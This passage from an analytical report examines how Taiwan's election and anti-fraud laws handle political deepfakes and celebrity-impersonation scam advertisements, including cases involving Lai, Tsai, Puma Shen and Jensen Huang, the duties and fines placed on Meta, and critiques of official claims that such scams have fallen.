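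Lin's criticisms suggest extending the period, protecting more people and giving the decision to a court. The first two changes would have covered many of the fakes described so far. But they would also involve the police in political speech all year round, and Hsu objected even to the police's existing role. She asked how ordinary officers could decide within hours where free speech ends, when prosecutors and judges need months, and warned that the police could become a tool for suppressing opponents. A court would be better able to recognise satire but would probably be slower, and speed matters most in the last days of a campaign.

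Another proposal is compulsory labelling. According to *AI深偽政治宣傳恐危害民主* (Central News Agency, 2026), the law professor 金孟華 argued in July 2026 that anyone who uses AI to imitate a person's voice or image for political purposes should have to label the result clearly as AI-generated. He also wanted clearer penalties for deliberately passing such material off as genuine. A label is a much smaller restriction than removal, and an honest satirist loses little by adding one. But anonymous accounts run from abroad would leave it out, and some viewers might then trust unlabelled fakes more because they would expect a fake to carry a label.

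### A president's voice in a satirical video

金孟華 made his proposal during a dispute about satire. On 24 July 2026 Wei Chun-yu, a former KMT director who makes satirical political videos, released a clip about cooking oil contaminated with the carcinogen benzopyrene. The narrator introduces himself as benzopyrene in a voice almost indistinguishable from President Lai's. The clip was meant to draw people to a KMT protest the next day.

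Wei said that police came to his home within two days and asked whether he had made the video and would take it down. The National Police Agency said that the officers were only checking facts and never asked him to remove it. The Criminal Investigation Bureau found signs of AI-generated audio, and the Interior Ministry said the video might involve forgery, defamation and breaches of the personal-data law. The Presidential Office accepted that parody is protected, but said that using a person's voice without permission is not. The KMT accused the government of censorship and selective enforcement. According to Lin, the video was still online in early October.

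The law dean 陳鋕雄 argued that the clip might also break the election law, because the parties had already chosen many of their candidates for November's local elections. He compared it to the fake of Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender, according to 三立新聞網 (2026), the news site of a Taiwanese broadcaster. His argument has little basis in the wording of the law. Lai was not a candidate, so neither the removal procedure nor the heavier penalty for deepfakes applied. The general ban on election falsehoods would require proof that Wei wanted to help or harm a particular candidate. The comparison with Zelensky is also weak, because soldiers might obey a fake surrender order, but nobody could believe that the president had confessed to being a chemical.

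A harder question is whether a realistic voice is enough or people must also believe the statement. The voice in Wei's clip was convincing, but the statement was absurd. If a realistic voice is enough, much political impersonation becomes suspect as the technology improves. Requiring a believable statement as well would protect most parody, but a malicious editor could still hide a plausible lie in a joke. Article 51-3 refers to false words and actions that others could take for real, which suggests the statement must be believable too. A label would have made clear who was speaking, but it would not have answered the Presidential Office's objection that Wei had used Lai's voice without permission. Tang had waived the right to require such permission when they let anyone remix their likeness.

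### Fakes that fell outside the procedure

In December 2024 a video of Ker Chien-ming, the DPP's leader in parliament, went viral on TikTok. Someone had changed the sound and subtitles in footage of a party news conference so that he seemed to say that Taiwan would be "in the dark" under his own party. Ker exposed the fake in a statement and took the case to prosecutors the next day. His colleague Wang Yi-chuan, whom another video had targeted, went with him. Wang said the fake version of him didn't use the Taiwanese expressions he normally uses. The police suspected that the Ker video came from abroad, according to the Taipei Times, but did not say who made it. Ker could not use the removal procedure because no election was under way. The DPP proposed tighter rules for TikTok that month (Taipei Times, *DPP propose tighter TikTok regulations*, 2024), although one legislator thought most of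 the altered videos were easy to recognize as fake.

The altered videos of Tsai Ing-wen in July 2025 falsely showed the former president endorsing a major recall campaign and drew thousands of interactions. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Video of Tsai Ing-wen Used in Political Disinformation Campaign* reports that experts and officials suspected a coordinated operation, possibly with links to China, but it doesn't identify who made the videos or mention any prosecution. The outcome again depended on whom the law protects. Tsai was neither a politician facing recall nor a lead proposer, so she had no right to the procedure, even though a former president's endorsement may sway more voters than anything a little-known proposer says.

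### The Taipei campaign of 2026

Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei in the local elections of 28 November 2026, could use every remedy the law offers, and his campaign shows which ones people used. The earliest case concerned a composite picture that placed him with naked women in what looked like a drug-taking scene. A man who admitted reposting it deleted the post and apologised, and Shen forgave him. Prosecutors treated the case as aggravated defamation rather than an election offence. They suspended it for two years on condition that the man attend legal education sessions, according to Focus Taiwan's *Man who reposted fake photo of Puma Shen granted deferred prosecution* (2026).

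They were tougher about a voice clone that appeared on 30 October, in which Shen seems to admit taking kickbacks on American arms purchases. 詹 (2026) reports in *散播沈伯洋收回扣深偽影音！ 桃檢火速起訴求刑1年* that a man in Taoyuan found the clip on a Facebook page shortly after midnight, downloaded it and posted it on Threads about half an hour later. Investigators arrested him and seized his phone, and a court released him on bail of NT$100,000. On 19 November, nine days before the vote, prosecutors charged him under Article 104 and asked for a year in prison.

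Prosecutors charged a man who had shared the fake, not the person who made it. Shen thought the clip came from abroad because the voice calls Taiwan "the island", a usage typical of mainland China. Prosecutors stressed that the man had not checked the clip before posting it, but they also have to prove that he wanted a candidate to lose.

Removal could be much faster than the law requires. Shen's office said that a fake of his voice came down 73 minutes after the office reported it through a new election-deepfake network run by MODA, Tang's former ministry, working with Meta (三立新聞網, *AI深偽沈伯洋聲音！數發部與Meta「73分鐘」通報＋下架假訊息*, 2026). This is one campaign's account of one success, and it is not clear whether the police had examined the recording first. If they had not, the platform acted voluntarily, without the check that the law imposes to protect genuine footage and satire.

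The fake drug video followed in early November. The 23-second clip shows a dazed man who resembles Shen breathing out white smoke, and one account claimed that an old video of him taking drugs had surfaced. 馬麗昕, head of research at the fact-checking group Fact Link, told Radio Free Asia that her first thought was that the man did not look much like Shen. Her team found the original, a Chinese internet user's video with the same background and details, and concluded that someone had swapped the face and retouched the result with AI. A university specialist in image detection confirmed that AI had generated parts of the clip.

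Fact Link did not identify the maker. The early spreaders it found included an account based in China, another that specialised in AI political memes and a third with a record of posting malicious deepfakes. Shen was a candidate, the vote was weeks away and the face was meant to be his, so this was the kind of fake that Article 51-3 was written for. But fact-checkers exposed it by finding the original footage, and Radio Free Asia mentioned no removal request or charge.

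*Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) reports that by 16 November the police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation and passed 145 of them, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, to the judicial authorities. These cases also include ordinary smears, invented opinion polls and false voting information, so the figures are not a count of deepfakes. But they show that the authorities relied far more on criminal investigation than on the removal procedure. Investigation works best against people in Taiwan who post under traceable accounts. The police agency's deputy head said it was hard to establish whether the material came from China because those responsible hide their location.

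## Taiwan's measures against scams that impersonate famous people

Scammers who impersonate celebrities also hide abroad, but they usually have to buy advertising from a company that can refuse to run it. Most of Taiwan's measures focus on these companies. Tang has since presented their 2022 video as an early warning of such scams, and now says the problem is close to solved.

### From the advertisement to the payment

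These scams begin with an advertisement in which a trusted person appears to recommend an investment. In November 2023, a fake video showed President Tsai Ing-wen and Vice-President Lai Ching-te doing so. In 2024, many advertisements showed Jensen Huang, the Taiwanese-born head of the chipmaker Nvidia, apparently selling cryptocurrency or offering free investment advice. Tang says that people who clicked sometimes ended up talking to a deepfake of Huang that answered them, and that retired engineers, schoolteachers and shopkeepers lost large sums.

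The ordinary version of the scam needs less technology. The advertisement leads to a large investment chat room, where strangers persuade the victim to hand over money and then block them (Taipei Times, 2025). Most of the people impersonated were less famous than Huang. In the second half of 2023, police asked platforms to remove about 50,000 investment advertisements. According to the Taipei Times, about 81 per cent of these impersonated Taiwanese stock market experts and financial advisers, and 9.4 per cent impersonated business leaders. Such an advertisement needs only a name and an ordinary photograph, so official counts of impersonation probably include many cases that don't involve deepfakes.

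Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), based on internal documents of Facebook's owner, reports that before the law changed, about 18 per cent of Meta's advertising in Taiwan broke at least one of the company's rules on false advertising or banned goods. These advertisements earned Meta about US$342 million a year.

### Finding the advertisements

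MODA began scanning advertising platforms automatically on 29 December 2023. Speed mattered because scammers were posting 5,000 to 10,000 advertisements a day, each lasting only a day or two, according to the ministry. MODA's reporting website, which began taking reports in September 2024, collects suspect advertisements from the public and from automated detection. Because software can recognise Huang's face but cannot determine whether Huang approved an advertisement, MODA asks the impersonated person or the responsible authority whether it is genuine. MODA tells the platform to remove the fakes and publishes the progress of each case. By July 2026 a removal cost about NT$111 (roughly US$3.50), according to CNA's *數發部網路詐騙通報破百萬 下架成本降至每件111元* (2026).

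Taiwan also blocks websites that scams send victims to. Its internet registry can stop the country's internet providers from translating a fraudulent domain name into an IP address, so the page no longer loads. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' performance report for 2025, *114年度施政績效報告*, records 49,221 fraudulent domains blocked that year, up from 30,914 in 2024.

Some people will always see a scam advertisement before it is removed, and the scammer can replace it in minutes. In 2025 the Criminal Investigation Bureau complained of an "endless loop" in which police kept asking for removals and Meta acted only when notified, Taiwan News reported. To prevent this, the government had to make platforms check who was paying for an advertisement before it appeared.

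### Making platforms responsible

Under the 2023 amendment to the Securities Investment Trust and Consulting Act, a platform that leaves a reported investment advertisement up for more than 24 hours shares liability for the victims' losses. Platforms also faced a fine of NT$120,000 for each breach, according to *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts* (Chung and Chung, May 2024). The amendment also required platforms to verify people who advertise financial products. Reuters found that Meta asked for more time, received it, and still did not satisfy the regulators.

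The electronic-signature reform of May 2024 dealt with false identities. Tang explained in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students* that anyone can produce an electronic signature, but a legal digital signature requires a certificate from the government or an authority it has approved. The law presumes that the person named in a digital signature signed it, so someone who says that a thief used their card has to provide evidence. Tang expected every advertiser to need a digital signature, which would mean that only the financial commentator Xie Jinhe could advertise under his name. Scammers had been getting past weaker checks by registering abroad and writing his surname with a simplified or similar-sounding character.

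The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which the Presidential Office's *總統府公報 第7734號* (2024) published on 31 July 2024, extended the duties to every kind of paid advertising on the largest platforms. It covers Google, YouTube, LINE, Facebook, Instagram, Threads and TikTok. The rules on verifying and naming advertisers took effect on 1 January 2025. They allow digital signatures but do not require them, which falls well short of what Tang had announced.

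### What an advertiser must now prove

Suppose a company wants to run a Facebook advertisement in which an AI-generated Jensen Huang recommends a trading app. It must satisfy these requirements:

1. The company, and whoever is paying if that is someone else, must send Meta a copy of an official document, such as a company registration or passport. Under MODA's verification rules, Meta must confirm it by a recognised method. A digital signature qualifies, but so does a one-time password, a matching bank account or a live video call with random questions. The applicant can also appear in person with the original document.
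2. The company must tell Meta that it made Huang's likeness with AI, and the advertisement must say so.
3. The advertisement must carry a label identifying it as advertising and name the company and the funder. One name is enough if Meta has verified both and rates them as low-risk.

*Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide to the Act by the law firm Winkler Partners, doesn't mention any duty to show that Huang agreed to the use of his face. The rules establish who is using it, but viewers still have to recognize for themselves that the person shown isn't him.

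If Meta skips the checks, MODA can impose the same range of fines as under the election law, up to NT$10 million, and repeat them until it complies. Once the authorities report the advertisement as a suspected scam, Meta has 24 hours to take it down. It must also suspend the account and give police the advertiser's details. If it fails to do so, it becomes jointly liable with the advertiser to compensate people who lost money because they believed the advertisement. In serious cases the government can also restrict the platform's traffic or block access to it.

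The threat of fines seems to have worked better than the fines themselves. Reuters reported that Meta's staff understood each unverified scam advertisement would cost the company US$180,000, and calculated that leaving Taiwan would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta then hurried to verify its advertisers. According to the Taipei Times, a reporter who later tried to buy test scam advertisements through unverified accounts could not target Taiwan.

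The actual penalties have been much smaller. Meta's first fine, in May 2025, was NT$500,000 (about US$17,000) for each of two advertisements that did not disclose who was behind them, according to the Taipei Times. Meta was then fined NT$15 million over 23 advertisements and, in August, NT$2.5 million for slow removal, according to TVBS News' *Meta fined NT$2.5 million for ad removal delay* (2025). In August 2026 MODA fined Meta NT$5 million twice on a single day, once under the rule on disclosing AI-generated or deepfake likenesses. Meta answered that it had dealt with more than 99 per cent of reported addresses within 24 hours, according to SETN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*. SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」* reported that KMT legislators had calculated an average fine of NT$31,000 per case and called for fines of up to NT$100 million.

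### The citizens' deliberation

Tang credits these laws to the public. In March 2024 the government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, asking what to do about the new threat to "information integrity". Thousands of people volunteered for an online assembly. According to Tang, the organisers chose 447 to mirror the population by gender, occupation, place of residence and other characteristics. They deliberated in 45 rooms of about ten people each, with help from AI that Tang compares to a glorified chess clock.

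Tang says that more than 85 per cent of participants approved a package of proposals that would make social media companies liable for a victim's full loss and have the government slow connections to the videos of companies that refuse to comply, without censoring them. Tang says the remaining 15 per cent or so said they could live with the result. In the Stanford conversation, soon after the assembly, Tang also said that participants largely favoured digital signatures and more oversight of large platforms.

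The design is better than an open online poll, which organised groups can flood with votes. But the organisers could choose only among people who had answered a text message and were willing to spend a day on the subject. These people's interest in online fraud may not have been typical, even though the organisers matched them to the population by occupation. Approval of the package also doesn't show how many people would have supported each part alone.

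Parliament changed the package before enacting it. Platforms are liable for losses only if they know about a suspect advertisement and then fail in their duties. Slowing connections became one of several sanctions for serious or persistent violations. The Act also permits complete blocking, which is harsher than what the participants proposed and is hard to reconcile with their wish to avoid censorship. MODA's reported sanctions against Meta have all been fines.

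Tang has also said that these were the people's ideas and not a minister's, which gives the assembly too much credit. Shared liability for investment advertisements had been law since 2023. At a workshop that year, Tang recommended electronic signatures against interactive deepfakes (Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Minister of Digital Affairs, Ms. Audrey Tang, Speaks at the UK-TW AI*, 2023). The assembly probably helped show politicians that stricter rules would be popular, and it may have contributed the idea of slowing connections.

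### Did the scams fall by 94 per cent?

Tang says that "deepfake impersonation scams" fell by more than 94 per cent in 2025 and that the problem is "now close to solved". In another talk, Tang went further, saying that people in Taiwan no longer see these scam advertisements on Facebook or YouTube.

The 94 per cent figure comes from MODA's scans, which found 38,139 advertisements impersonating somebody in the worst week of 2024 and an average of 2,278 a week, or more than 300 a day, in December 2025. It measures the fall in advertisements, not in scams, victims or money lost. It also does not separate deepfakes from stolen photographs, and Tang has sometimes used the more accurate phrase "impersonation scam ads". Comparing the worst week of one year with an average from the end of the next exaggerates the fall if that week was unusual, and some of the fall may have happened in 2024.

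Other counts of advertisements are less encouraging. Taiwan's financial regulator collected 23,330 reports of scam advertisements on Meta and Google in the first five months of 2025, 7.1 per cent more than a year earlier, according to 陳于晴 of the financial news site 鉅亨網. By the end of 2025, reports to MODA's website had led to 260,444 confirmed removals in 15 months. By mid-July 2026 the total had passed 500,000, so the monthly rate had roughly doubled. More reports can result from more vigilant users and better detection, and the website also accepts reports of other kinds of fraud. Even so, these figures make it unlikely that the problem is nearly over.

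Meta's own tests suggest that identity checks explain only part of the decline. Reuters reports that verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by at most 29 per cent in the places that required it. Searches may also be an unreliable measure of scam advertisements. According to the same documents, Meta worked out which words regulators in Japan typed into its public advertising library, ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent results, then added the tactic to a playbook for other countries. Meta says this isn't misleading because the deleted advertisements also disappear from its platforms. Reuters doesn't report that Meta did this in Taiwan, but the tactic could distort the results of a scan for known names and phrases.

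Police figures for losses are the best evidence of real improvement. They cover all reported fraud, including fake shops and romance scams:

| Month | Cases | Losses (NT$ billion) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 19,590 | 13.11 | TVBS News |
| July 2025 | 15,177 | 8.14 | TVBS News |
| October 2025 | 13,673 | just over 6 | Taipei Times |

Losses fell slightly further to NT$5.99 billion in November 2025, according to TWSE, Taiwan's stock exchange. In April 2026 they were about NT$4.93 billion from 13,851 cases, according to Washinmura's *MOI* (2026), a summary of an Interior Ministry announcement. That is 62 per cent below August 2024, but the number of cases fell by only 29 per cent and hardly changed after October, so the average victim now loses much less. Fewer big investment frauds could explain this, though fake investments still caused the largest losses in October 2025,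 at NT$2.48 billion. Banks had also introduced early-warning systems for suspicious accounts, so we can't attribute the whole fall to the advertising law.

### Where the scammers went

Scammers who now find it hard to buy advertisements can send messages instead. Tang has described thieves who copy the photographs of "micro-influencers", people with fewer than ten thousand followers, and use AI to build cloned accounts with invented life stories. The clone chats with followers for a long time before it mentions an investment. The advertising rules do not cover these messages because nobody pays to promote them. Tang's description of this wave of fraud suggests that impersonation is not close to being solved.

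A survey reported by GASA (2026), an international anti-scam alliance, found that phone calls became a less common channel for scams in Taiwan between 2025 and 2026, while email, social media and messaging apps became more common. About 65 per cent of scam attempts occurred on platforms with private messaging, and 23 per cent of respondents had seen scams in digital advertisements. In September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs asked platforms to focus on fake accounts and to warn users about risky private messages and friend requests.

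Some of the fraud also moved abroad. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same advertisements more often in other countries. Meta's staff recognised that this shifted the harm to those countries and let Meta recover much of the revenue it had lost.

### Privacy, free speech and the burden on platforms

The privacy objection is that honest advertisers must hand over identity documents to companies that thieves may hack. Tang made this argument against photocopied documents, because a thief can reuse a photocopy elsewhere, while a digital signature is valid for only one document at one time. But MODA's rules require a copy of the identity document for every remote check, even when the applicant also uses a digital signature, so the risk that Tang wanted to remove remains. Tang's longer-term answer was a digital wallet that can prove one fact about a person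 without revealing others. MODA began trials of a wallet in December 2025, but for visitor registration and parcel collection, not advertising.

Tang also worried about anonymous speech, especially by whistleblowers. They answered that the law covers only paid promotion. It leaves out Wikipedia and the forum PTT, and people can still post anonymously on Facebook if they don't pay to boost the post. This resolves the worry for most speech, but a whistleblower who pays to promote a post has to give a name. Mistaken removals are harder to defend. The Act protects platforms from claims for damages when they suspend somebody while complying with it, so a cautious platform has good reason to remove content before checking it. Supporters regard blocking a whole platform as a last resort. The legal scholar 羅承宗 praises both the power to block platforms and the requirement that foreign platforms appoint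 a local representative, because years of polite requests had achieved little.

Platforms object to advertiser verification mainly because of its cost. Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers worldwide would cost about US$2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 per cent. Its spokesperson called verification "not a silver bullet". However, Meta's documents indicate that it could introduce the checks in any country within six weeks, and its revenue in the year of the estimate was US$164.5 billion. According to MODA's explanatory note, Taiwan spares smaller companies by regulating only platforms that reach more than 5 per cent of the population each month and carry a risk of fraud. Verification also costs scammers money, but they may be able to obtain genuine documents cheaply by registering a shell company abroad, and a verified name is of little use to police if they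 cannot reach the person behind it.
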